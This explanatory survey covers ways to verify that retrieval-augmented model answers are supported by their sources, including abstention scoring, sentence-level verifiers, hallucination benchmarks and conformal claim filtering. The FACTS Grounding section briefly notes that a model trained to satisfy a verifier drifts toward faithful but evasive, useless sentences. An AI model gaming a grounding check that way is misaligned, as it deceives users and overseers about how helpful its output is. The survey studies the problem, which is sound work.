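Joren and colleagues advise against declining whenever the context is insufficient, because the models they tested were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Sometimes the model knew the answer from training, and sometimes it guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. They therefore used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate the chance of a wrong answer from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. The system abstains when the combined score falls below a threshold.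 This improved accuracy among the answered questions by 2% to 10% in the better cases. It made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, because the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight.

A more basic drawback of the combined rule for grounded drafting is that it favours correct answers regardless of their source, so an answer can pass because the model is confident, even if none of the retrieved passages support it. That may suit a trivia service, but a council that promises text drawn from its own pages needs a gate that checks whether those pages support the answer.

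### How SURE-RAG scores an answer

Qiu and colleagues built SURE-RAG to apply that test. It needs the question, the passages and a candidate answer, so it runs after a model has proposed an answer but before the user sees it.

If the answer is long, the system first splits it into claims. A small language model called DeBERTa then reads each claim with each passage and gives three probabilities that add up to 1: that the passage supports the claim, that it refutes the claim, and that it does neither. Software condenses all these probabilities into a short list of features, which fall into four blocks:

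| Block | Features | What they capture |
|---|---|---|
| Claim coverage | Most likely relation for each claim | Whether the central claims have support |
| Relation strength | Highest support, highest refutation, average neutral score | The strongest evidence on each side |
| Uncertainty | Spread of the probabilities, disagreement, conflict | Whether the evidence is unstable |
| Retrieval (optional) | Uncertainty of the search | How far to trust the search results |

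A logistic regression turns the features into a probability for each of three labels. "Supported" means the passages establish the central content of the answer, and "refuted" means they contradict at least one central claim. "Insufficient" covers everything else, including cases where a step is missing or where the passages contradict one another and the conflict can't be resolved.

The system doesn't rely on the probability of support alone. It calculates

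*s* = P(supported) − β × *u*

where *u* is an uncertainty penalty and β sets how heavily it counts. The penalty grows when the three labels have similar probabilities, when the passages disagree, when claims lack support, and, optionally, when the search itself looks unreliable. The system answers only if "supported" is the most likely label and *s* reaches a threshold, τ. Otherwise it abstains.

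Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.5 and τ is 0.70. An answer with a 0.80 probability of support and a penalty of 0.30 scores 0.65, so the system withholds it. An answer with a 0.74 probability of support and a penalty of 0.05 scores 0.715, so the system returns it. The operator can adjust τ, much as GopherCite's operator can adjust the threshold on its reward score.

### Why the best passage and the average passage both mislead

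Qiu and colleagues compared SURE-RAG with two simpler baselines, which pool the passage scores by taking their maximum or their mean. Both baselines use the same DeBERTa model as SURE-RAG, so the comparison tests only how to combine the scores.

Suppose the adviser asks about 12 Mill Lane, and the candidate answer is that the house doesn't qualify for a grant. The answer depends on two facts: the council's planning register gives 2005 as the year of construction, and the grant page excludes homes built after 1990. Here are invented support scores for five retrieved passages:

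| What the search found | Support scores | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 0.85, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| The exclusion, but no register entry | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

The maximum is the same in both rows. With a threshold of 0.5, using the maximum accepts the answer even when no evidence shows how old the house is, while using the mean rejects the answer even when the evidence is complete.

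The mean also hides contradictions. Suppose the candidate answer gives the deadline as 30 April. The sentence with the real deadline gets a refutation probability of 0.90, and four passages on other subjects get 0.05 each. The mean is (0.90 + 4 × 0.05) ÷ 5, or 0.22, which is low even though the answer is wrong. With 19 unrelated passages, the mean would drop to 0.09.

SURE-RAG keeps the highest refutation score as a separate feature, so the 0.90 enters the regression unchanged. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly separates the passages for each claim into a supporting set and a refuting set.

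A missing step is harder to detect because none of the features records which facts an answer requires. The regression can only detect the gap from the pattern of scores, such as one strong passage among four neutral ones. But an answer that needs only one fact, such as the maximum grant, would produce the same pattern even when the evidence is complete. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reason across passages. Their benchmark probably understates the difficulty, because its questions come from a collection designed to need several facts, while advisers would also ask questions that need only one.

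### What the benchmark contains

That collection is HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. Qiu and colleagues turned 900 of its questions into 4,026 examples, with an average of five passages each, by changing either the evidence or the answer:

| Condition | Construction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All the necessary facts, plus distracting passages | Supported |
| Partial | At least one necessary fact removed | Insufficient |
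| Hard-insufficient | Passages on the right topic that lack the necessary link | Insufficient |
| Irrelevant | Distracting passages only | Insufficient |
| Refuted | Original evidence, with a name, number, date or yes/no changed in the answer | Refuted |

The SURE-RAG paper kept all versions of a question together in either the training data or the test data, so that the system couldn't learn a test question from one of its variants.

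The main measure is macro-F1, which calculates an F1 score for each label and averages the three, so that rare labels count as much as common ones:

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Maximum of the passage scores | 0.5948 |
| Word overlap alone | 0.6101 |
| Mean of the passage scores | 0.6516 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.7284 |
| SURE-RAG without search scores | 0.8370 |
| Plain cross-encoder | 0.8888 |
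| SURE-RAG | 0.8951 |
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.9075 |

Calibration adjusts the probabilities on development data so that they match how often the system is right.

Pooling does badly here. Taking the maximum is slightly worse than counting shared words. GPT-4o's score is less informative, because it comes from a sample of 438 examples and GPT-4o was not trained on this benchmark, while SURE-RAG was trained on examples built the same way. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, well behind current ones.

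The most informative comparison is with the plain cross-encoder, another DeBERTa model that reads the question, the answer and all the passages as one text and predicts the label directly. Uncalibrated SURE-RAG beats it by 0.0063, which is less than the cross-encoder's variation between training runs. Qiu and colleagues describe the two as on a par and argue for SURE-RAG because an engineer can inspect its features.

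Even that parity depends on the search scores. The benchmark's scores come from how Qiu and colleagues built it, so they may contain hints about the correct label. Without them, SURE-RAG falls to 0.8370, and with scores from an ordinary keyword search it reaches 0.8347. Both figures are well above mean pooling, as Qiu and colleagues stress, but below the cross-encoder, which doesn't use search scores. Removing the features for disagreement, conflict or claim coverage made almost no difference. For claim coverage this is unsurprising, because every answer in the test consists of a single claim.

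In another check, Qiu and colleagues kept the question and answer fixed and replaced the full evidence with partial, hard-insufficient or irrelevant passages. SURE-RAG gave the full evidence a higher probability of support in every comparison. The average drop was 0.80 for irrelevant passages and 0.42 for partial ones. Partial evidence is therefore the hardest of these to tell from full evidence, and in a council's system it would also be the most dangerous, because the draft would look well sourced.

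### One answer in six is still unsafe

For the decision to answer, an unsafe answer is one whose correct label is "refuted" or "insufficient". When the system answers only the 30% of examples with the highest scores, SURE-RAG's risk is 0.1642, compared with 0.2588 for mean pooling. That is a reduction of 37%, but about one answer in six is still unsafe. For every 1,000 examples, the published risks give these totals:

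| Answers given | Unsafe with mean pooling | Unsafe with SURE-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 78 | 49 |
| 500 | 189 | 180 |
| 700 | 375 | 382 |

The advantage has almost gone at 50% coverage and has disappeared at 70%. This is partly because the published figures imply that only about a third of the test answers were supported, so about half the answers given at 70% coverage must be unsafe, however well the system ranks them. In the strict setting, SURE-RAG gives 300 answers, of which about 251 are safe. Given the same proportion of supported answers in the test set, it therefore withholds more than a fifth of them.

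Since risk depends on what people ask, an operator would have to measure it again on real questions and choose a new threshold, which can be difficult. Qiu and colleagues tried to hold risk below a fixed limit, but the necessary thresholds left too few answers to be useful. Bacellar chose thresholds that met a risk target on one half of the data, but they missed it on the other half in 56% to 67% of random splits.

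### Constructed gaps and natural ones

Removing a fact from a set of passages can leave traces unrelated to whether the remaining evidence is sufficient. Qiu and colleagues first tried to build their benchmark from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, but dropped it as a main test because baselines using only text length or word overlap outscored SURE-RAG. On the HotpotQA version, the best such baseline reaches 68% of SURE-RAG's score.

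Chen and colleagues show how strong these traces can be. They made a test from HotpotQA by replacing one necessary passage with a distracting one. A simple measure of how many of the question's important words appeared in each passage identified the sufficient set 94.1% of the time, but only 51.0% of the time, close to chance, after they added the same 20 passages to both sets. This is a good reason to distrust high scores on artificial gaps, although Qiu and colleagues used a different test, which includes insufficient passages with many shared words.

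Some of the altered answers are also faulty. GPT-4o checked 300 of them and accepted 260 as genuine contradictions. Some swaps had produced an answer of the wrong type.

The most worrying result is on HaluBench, a collection of longer and more natural answers labelled as safe or unsafe. The ranking reverses there, with SURE-RAG scoring an F1 of 0.3343 for detecting unsafe answers and GPT-4o scoring 0.7389. The best pooling baseline scores 0.4863, so SURE-RAG's way of combining passage scores does worse on this test than the simple methods it was designed to replace.

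SURE-RAG may have done worse on HaluBench because it learned patterns particular to its own benchmark. This is a likelier explanation than Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that checking sufficiency and detecting natural hallucinations are different problems. The labels do differ, since HaluBench doesn't separate refuted answers from insufficiently supported ones, but both tasks involve judging whether a text goes beyond its evidence. The HaluBench result is the better guide to how SURE-RAG would do in a drafting system, which writes paragraphs that are more like HaluBench's answers than HotpotQA's short ones.

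### Naming the missing fact

When SURE-RAG refuses to answer, the adviser learns that the evidence on 12 Mill Lane is insufficient, but not what is missing. In *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, Zhang and Sun (2026) describe CERTIFY, a system that identifies the facts a question requires and searches for each one separately. It answers only if it can link every required fact to a passage about the right person or thing. For 12 Mill Lane, it could report that no source gives the year of construction, and the adviser could then look it up.

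Zhang and Sun tested CERTIFY by asking each question twice, once with a necessary passage deleted from the collection and once without the deletion. When the passage was missing, CERTIFY answered only about 8% of the questions. When it abstained and the gap was traceable, it named the deleted fact 87.6% of the time. But decisions based on a general model's judgement of whether the same passages were sufficient were equally accurate overall, so CERTIFY helps more with explaining refusals than with deciding when to refuse.

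CERTIFY also needs 17 to 22 model calls per question. On MuSiQue it answered 30.8% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 47.2% for Search-R1, a search agent that almost always answers. Search-R1 answered 81.5% of the questions whose evidence Zhang and Sun had deleted.

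## MiniCheck and ContextCheck: testing each sentence for support

SURE-RAG gives one verdict on a whole answer, but a paragraph needs a verdict on each sentence, because one sentence can give a wrong deadline even when the other four are sound. A verifier checks each sentence once the draft is finished. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model that made this kind of check possible with little compute. Accuracy has been harder to achieve, partly because most sentences in a decent draft are sound, so even a good verifier raises many false alarms.

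### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose the repair-grant draft reads: "The council offers repair grants of up to £2,000. They close to applications on 31 March." To test the second sentence, a system goes through five steps:

1. It chooses the unit to test, either the whole sentence or smaller claims split out of it.
2. It fills in missing context, so that "They" becomes "Repair grants".
3. It pairs the claim with one or more source passages.
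4. A model scores how well each passage supports the claim.
5. The system compares the score with a threshold and passes or blocks the sentence.

In MiniCheck's version, a model *M* reads a document *D* with a claim *c* and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. With several documents, the best one counts:

support(*c*) = max over *j* of *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*)

The claim passes if its score exceeds a threshold *t*, which MiniCheck sets at 0.5 for every kind of text. MiniCheck notes that most verifiers give scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to *t* make little difference. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.6 may therefore barely change what the system blocks.

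Taking the maximum score assumes that a single document can support the whole claim, so the system will block a supported sentence if its evidence is split between two chunks. Joining the chunks before scoring avoids this, though MiniCheck didn't find it necessary on its data. MiniCheck also merged contradicted claims with unsupported ones because contradictions were rare in that data.

A general language model can do the same job when prompted. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives the model a document and one sentence, and instructs it to accept the sentence only if the document directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in it. Paraphrases and bare connectives such as "In summary" are allowed. The model is also told to reject the sentence when in doubt, which works like a stricter threshold and likewise blocks more sentences that are in fact supported.

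### How MiniCheck learned what a missing fact looks like

The errors that matter are often small. In an example from *MiniCheck*, one speaker in an interview reports that airlines consider both weather and labour problems beyond their control. Another speaker accepts the weather excuse but rejects the labour one. A summary states that airlines blame both "but experts disagree", which is wrong about weather because the disagreement is only about labour. To catch the error, a verifier has to separate the facts in the sentence and combine remarks from different parts of the interview.

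Few training examples of that kind existed, so the researchers had GPT-4 help to build them in two ways.

The first method starts from a claim. In the council's case, the claim might be that 12 Mill Lane doesn't qualify for a repair grant. GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish this only when combined, such as one dating the house to 2005 and another excluding homes built after 1990. It then writes a document that supports the claim by including both, and a second document that leaves one out. The second document becomes an unsupported example if GPT-4 confirms that the rest doesn't establish the claim.

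The second method starts from a human-written document. Software splits it into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each in a sentence. The software then deletes one source sentence at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The researchers also paired each summary sentence with the other two parts of the document, which sometimes repeat the same information in other words.

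Both methods produce near-identical pairs with opposite labels, so a model can't do well in training by counting shared words. The researchers trained Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment collection.

### Level with GPT-4 for 24 cents

SURE-RAG did well on artificial gaps and badly on natural answers. MiniCheck avoided that problem by testing mostly on text that models had written without anyone planting errors in it. Its collection, LLM-AggreFact, combines ten human-labeled datasets and has about 13,000 test claims from news summaries, summaries of interviews and meetings, answers by chatbots and search engines, and Wikipedia.

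The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, the best earlier small model | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |

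The difference in cost made sentence-by-sentence checking practical for a service with many users. But on answers to questions written by specialists, MiniCheck's accuracy was 59.0% and GPT-4's 59.2%, not far above guessing. A professional adviser's questions are probably more like those than like news summaries. Matching GPT-4 as it was in early 2024 is also no longer a strong result.

### Whether to split the sentence

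Splitting a sentence into smaller claims should make each one easier to test, and it shows the reader which part failed. It also requires more comparisons. The MiniCheck paper cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

In the researchers' own test, splitting sentences into individual facts raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy only from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled its cost to $212. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. The researchers advise against splitting for the support test unless it brings a clear gain, but accept that it may help a search find evidence for each fact.

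Splitting a sentence can also lose part of what it asserts. The council's page supports both halves of "Grants stop at £2,000 because applications close on 31 March", but it doesn't support the "because". A verifier that checks the halves separately will pass both and miss the error.

A similar fault appears in *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025), which describes a system from the drug company Novo Nordisk that turns biomedical answers into triples of subject, relation and object. In one test claim, a protein represses another, RhoA, in response to the activation of a third, SRC. The system's triples are that the protein inhibits RhoA and that SRC activation induces the protein. The first triple omits the condition, and the second adds a claim that isn't in the original.

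On the SciFact claims, TripleCheck had an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the best other system not trained on SciFact. More usefully, it checks each triple against a database of relations that the company extracted from papers, patents and trials, as well as against the retrieved passages. The database supported about 10% of the claims that SciFact labels unsupported or contradicted. One was the well-established claim that vitamin B12 deficiency raises homocysteine in the blood. González and colleagues propose fetching a better source for such claims.

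*PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the evidence and leaves the draft whole. GPT-4o mini reduces the retrieved passages to short facts relevant to the question, drafts an answer from them, and scores the draft's support from 0 to 1. A draft that scores below a fixed threshold goes back for revision. On SQuAD, where the answers are short phrases from a passage, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 95.1%. Scoring drafts against the unsplit passages gave only 63.6%.

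Much of that gain may come from brevity. In a sample of 100 questions, the median answer length fell from 71 tokens to 2, the same as for the reference answers. On medical questions answered with yes, no or maybe, accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 73.3%. The method can also hide an omission, because the scorer receives only the extracted facts.

### Reading the surrounding sentences

The AIS standard requires rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense without its context. To test whether this step helps verifiers, the MiniCheck researchers had GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven of the datasets. It changed 11% to 57% of them, depending on the dataset. GPT-4's accuracy as a verifier stayed the same, and MiniCheck's dropped by 0.6 points.

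Their explanation is that a model can often infer what a pronoun refers to when the claim and the document share a subject. This is plausible for a news summary tested against its own article. But a council may have separate pages on repair grants, insulation grants and heating loans, each with a deadline, and a model that resolved the pronoun wrongly would check the sentence against the wrong scheme. The researchers still expect rewriting to matter for retrieval, because a search for "They close on 31 March" doesn't name what closes.

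The ETRACER system by Chu and colleagues avoids rewriting by putting the whole response and all the source sentences into one input, with a marker after each sentence. The model, which has 395 million parameters, builds a numerical representation of each marker that reflects the entire input. A small network then takes the representations for one response sentence and one source sentence, and labels the pair as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A response of five sentences and a source of three produce fifteen labels in a single pass.

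To measure how much the surrounding text contributes, Chu and colleagues trained the same model on the same data but gave it only one pair of sentences at a time. Its F1 score for contradictions was 70.0, compared with 89.2 for the version given all the text. For example, if one source sentence gives the deadline as 31 March and a similar one from another document gives 30 April, having both makes it easier to tell which agrees with the draft.

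ETRACER's gain came from detecting contradictions. Its overall score of 82.4 averages its scores for contradiction and support, which puts support at about 75.6, below the 78.1 that GPT-4o reached with seven worked examples. Most of the contradictions were also artificial. Annotators found only 94 natural ones in 700 responses, and others then wrote 3,246 more and added them to the sources. Real disagreements between documents may be less clear-cut, for instance when two pages use the same word for different schemes.

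### What a good verifier blocks

Whether any of these verifiers is good enough depends on how many of the draft's sentences are unsupported. A verifier that catches 80% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones has a balanced accuracy of 85%. In a draft of 1,000 sentences, 50 of them unsupported, it would catch 40 of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flag 95 supported ones.

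| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound sentences | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check reduces the share of unsupported sentences in the remaining text from 5% to 1.2%, as the council wants. But 95 of the 135 blocked sentences, or 70%, were supported. Staff who review the blocked sentences may stop reading them carefully once they find that most of the alarms are false.

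If the verifier wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, a sound draft of 20 sentences has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of passing untouched. Real errors probably cluster, because a verifier that misreads one sentence about a table is likely to misread the next. Clustering would let more drafts through intact but damage the others more. Under independence, the false-flag rate would have to fall to 3.4% for half of all sound 20-sentence drafts to pass untouched. Raising the threshold for flagging a sentence would achieve that, but it would result in more than 10 missed errors.

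A better drafting model makes the proportion of false alarms higher. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports how often six older models made unsupported or contradicted statements in answers to one set of questions. The rate ran from 4.4% of responses for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Here is what a check with the same 80% and 10% rates would do to 1,000 responses from each:

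| Drafting model | Responses with an error | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 512 | 410 | 49 | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 35 | 96 | 27% |

Both rows use the same verifier. A verifier chosen for its precision on a benchmark full of bad drafts will have much lower precision on good drafts.

### RAGTruth: marking the exact words

The error rates for those six models come from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses that models wrote from supplied sources when answering questions, summarising news, and turning structured data into prose. Human annotators marked the exact words at fault and sorted each marked span into one of four types, based on whether it conflicts with the source or has no basis in it, and whether the fault is evident or subtle. In the repair-grant draft, "30 April" would be a conflict and "about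 six weeks" would be baseless.

Researchers convert the spans into whatever unit they need. For a sentence-level test, *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) splits each response into sentences and uses word matching to transfer the span labels to them. Many other papers, including *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count the whole response as bad if it contains any marked span. Response-level scoring is more lenient because a verifier gets full credit for flagging a bad response, even if it flagged a sound sentence and missed the faulty one. A system that blocks individual sentences therefore needs sentence-level results.

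### A commercial check

Several companies sell grounding checks that developers can add to a drafting system. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Context*, describe the one from their company, Deepchecks. It works as follows:

1. Software splits the draft into claims of at most 60 tokens, which usually keeps sentences whole.
2. A small classifier removes text that makes no factual claim, such as greetings and titles.
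3. The software cuts the source documents into chunks, and a search picks the most relevant ones for each claim.
4. An entailment model with room for only 512 tokens gives the probability that each chunk supports the claim.
5. A formula combines the probabilities into one score for the draft and gives extra weight to failures.

The second step prevents false alarms on sentences like "I hope this helps", which no source supports. The third lets a small model handle long documents, but it brings back the retrieval problem. If the search misses the chunk that supports a claim, the claim looks invented. Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that the small window raises this risk. The single score in the last step is convenient for monitoring a service, but a developer would need the separate results for each claim to block one sentence.

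They compared the check with other methods on RAGTruth's whole-response labels. Precision here is the share of flagged responses that contain a marked error, and recall is the share of responses with marked errors that the method flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
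| Deepchecks | 79.4 | 87.1 | 83.1 |
| RAG-HAT, trained on RAGTruth | 87.3 | 80.8 | 83.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo's results confirm the base-rate arithmetic. On the question-answering part, it found 90.6% of the bad responses, but two out of three responses it flagged had no marked error.

Deepchecks' result is strong for a model that hadn't trained on the dataset, but the comparison isn't quite fair because its overall precision and recall are plain averages of the three tasks. The other methods' overall figures are weighted towards the structured-data task, as happens when all the responses are pooled and one task contains most of the errors. That task is Deepchecks' weakest, with an F1 of 72.2, so pooling would probably lower its score. If every method's figures were plain averages, RAG-HAT would drop to about 78 and Deepchecks would lead. Since the ranking changes with the averaging method, the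 developer's best guide is a test on the service's own drafts.

### The detail beside the headline

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) argues that verifiers tend to test the most prominent part of a claim and accept the rest along with it. The 10 bad sentences that the verifier misses in the base-rate example will therefore probably be ones whose errors are in the less prominent parts.

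One of their examples is a clinical trial for a type of breast cancer, open only to Japanese women with tumours larger than 2 cm. In the false claim, the disease and tumour size are correct, but women of any geographic or ethnic background can join. The equivalent for the grant page would be "Repair grants go up to £2,000 for homes of any age." The sum is correct and easy to find, but the last five words are wrong.

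Older benchmarks don't expose this habit, because their builders usually made a false claim by changing its most conspicuous element, such as a number or a name. A verifier that checks only the headline fact will reject those claims correctly. To separate the two behaviours, Liu, Rao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini map how the facts behind a true claim fit together, corrupt one of the less obvious relationships, and write a new claim that kept the directly stated facts intact. One researcher checked the results and kept about 200 claims for each of three kinds of source: trial reports, tables and charts. These are the results of four of the eight commercial models on trial reports:

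| Model | True claims accepted | Conspicuous errors rejected | Less prominent errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7% | 91.1% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |

All eight models did worse on the less prominent errors, for every kind of source. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, from 87.3% to 60.6% on charts.

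The models already had the evidence they needed, and accuracy on trial reports barely changed when the researchers listed the relevant facts separately in the prompt. It rose when they also explained how the facts related to one another. The difficulty is in combining the facts, so highlighting the right passages for a verifier won't solve the problem.

Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem either. Telling Gemini 3.0 Flash to break the claim into parts and reject it if any part lacked support made it catch more of the hidden errors, but also reject more true claims. Training a small open model on such examples had a similar effect. Liu, Rao and colleagues conclude that the commercial models differ in how readily they reject a claim, but hardly at all in how well they reason. This conclusion fits the two models they compared closely, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fits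 GPT-5.4 less well, which accepted more true claims than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also rejected more hidden errors for all three kinds of source, though some margins are small.

Verifiers have clearly improved since MiniCheck, even though the tests are too different to compare directly. They still raise false alarms, however, and GPT-5.4 rejected about 20% of the true claims about trials. With the same error rates, a check on 1,000 sentences, 50 of them bad, would catch 47 of the bad ones and block 188 sound ones. The trial claims require medical and numerical reasoning, so verifiers should do better on a council's plain sentences, and newer models may do better too.

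A verifier can also correctly reject a sentence for the wrong reason. In a side experiment, GPT-4o mini checked its own answers to difficult science questions. It rejected 75 of its wrong answers but identified the actual mistake in only 19. A system that rewrites a sentence based on the verifier's explanation could therefore change the wrong part.

### FACTS Grounding: faithful and useless

"The council runs a repair-grant scheme, and its website has the details" would pass any support test because it is faithful to the page, but it doesn't help the adviser. Training a drafting model to satisfy a verifier encourages sentences like this.

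*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalizes evasive answers. Each test gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request for a long answer based only on that document. Several other language models judge whether the response fulfils the request and whether the document fully supports it, and the response has to pass on both counts. If 80 of 100 responses are fully grounded but 8 of those are evasive, the score is 72%.

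The first version had 1,719 examples, about half of them private so that developers couldn't train on them. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results with 83.6%. A second version followed in December 2025 with new judges and a new judging prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the rule that a grounded but evasive response counts as inaccurate. Google DeepMind (2025) put Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, in charge of the private examples and the testing.

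*The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first across the full set of FACTS tests in December 2025, scored 69.0% on grounding, plus or minus 2.1 points. The judges had changed, so the drop from 83.6% doesn't mean that models got worse. One unsupported sentence fails a whole response, so the score also doesn't mean that three sentences in ten were unsupported. An error rate of 1.8% per sentence would be enough to produce it if every response had 20 sentences, errors were independent and none of the failures came from evasion.

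The judges are also verifiers and have the same weaknesses. Using several reduces the effect of any one model's bias, but they may all miss the same subtle error.

Counting evasion as failure makes sense when the document can satisfy the request, but when it can't, the system should say so. A developer who tuned the system on FACTS Grounding alone would be rewarding it for answering every request, including those the document can't satisfy.

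## Conformal factuality: removing claims until an error limit is met

MiniCheck blocks any claim that scores below 0.5, but a council can't tell from that threshold how many of its paragraphs will still contain an unsupported claim. With the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), the operator chooses an error limit, such as one faulty answer in five. The method then uses a set of answers whose claims somebody has already checked to find a threshold that meets that limit. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching error rates to a model's output without knowing how the model works.

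### Finding the threshold

The method has five steps:

1. The operator collects *n* questions like those the system will receive, and the system drafts an answer to each. These are the calibration answers.
2. Software splits each answer into claims and scores them. Any scoring method will do, including the verifiers in the previous section.
3. Annotators label each claim as supported or unsupported.
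4. For each answer *i*, software finds *r*ᵢ, the lowest threshold that removes all its unsupported claims. If the system keeps only claims that score above the threshold, *r*ᵢ is the highest score among the unsupported ones.
5. Software sorts these values and uses the *k*th smallest as the threshold for all future answers, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the error limit, and the brackets mean rounding up.

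Suppose a calibration answer has supported claims that score 0.92 and 0.50, and unsupported ones that score 0.63 and 0.20. Its *r* is 0.63. A threshold of 0.63 removes both unsupported claims, but also the supported claim that scores 0.50.

Suppose nine calibration answers have thresholds of 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.90. With an error limit of 20%, *k* is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉, or 8, so the cutoff is the eighth smallest value, 0.63. If the claims in a new answer score 0.95, 0.81, 0.60 and 0.35, the system keeps the first two and deletes the others, whether or not the sources support them.

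The formula has *n* + 1 in it because the new answer also has an *r*, although nobody knows its value. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its *r* is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than 0.63, and in that case the system deletes every unsupported claim in the answer. More generally, if there are no ties,

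1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is supported) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

Stricter limits need more calibration answers. At a 10% limit, the nine answers give a threshold of 0.90, and only the claim at 0.95 survives. At 5%, *k* is 10, but there is no tenth value, so the system can only meet the limit by deleting every claim. A 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration answers.

### What the guarantee covers

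With a 20% error limit, on average at least 80% of answers will have no unsupported claims left. The limit applies to whole answers, so an answer with one unsupported claim among ten counts as an error.

The guarantee applies to the average across questions, not to any single answer. The system could succeed on 95% of questions about repair grants and 50% of questions about planning appeals, as long as the average is high enough. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With only nine answers per set, about one set in five would produce a threshold with a long-run success rate below 70%. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time, and their measured success rate still varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

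The guarantee also depends on how claims are labelled. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google and accepted subjective ones, so their guarantee was about truth. For a grounded system, annotators need to compare each claim with the retrieved passages. If they accept "Repair grants are £2,000" when the page has "up to £2,000", the system can repeat that error in every answer without exceeding its error limit.

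The guarantee covers the list of surviving claims. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 merge that list into prose, and the guarantee applies to the prose only if the merging adds nothing.

### How much text the first tests removed

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers that GPT-4 wrote without source documents, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many supported the claim.

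| Task | Fully correct answers before | Fully correct answers after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions from Google searches | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| Maths problems | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

The system removed around half the claims from most biographies, so it wasn't reaching its target just by withholding whole biographies of obscure people. A Canadian journalist's biography lost his birth date and award nominations but kept the outline of his career. The system removed every claim from one biography, of a Colombian high jumper, and suggested a search engine instead.

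### Nearly empty answers

An answer with no claims left has no unsupported claims, so the method counts it as a success. One empty answer about a high jumper matters little, but later tests on RAG systems produced far more empty answers.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied the method to an agentic system that could search up to three times before drafting. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets and repeatedly split them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. For every 100 questions from Natural Questions, the results with GPT-6 Luna work out roughly as follows:

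| Target | Fully supported answers | Answers with an unsupported claim | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 80% | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 |

The 80% target seems worthwhile, since it halves the number of faulty answers and loses only about three good ones. At 95%, the system is almost useless. Only 11% of all claims survive, so even the 15 good answers may be fragments. How much is lost depends heavily on the questions. At the same 95% target, GPT-6 Luna still gave some answer to 51% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA.

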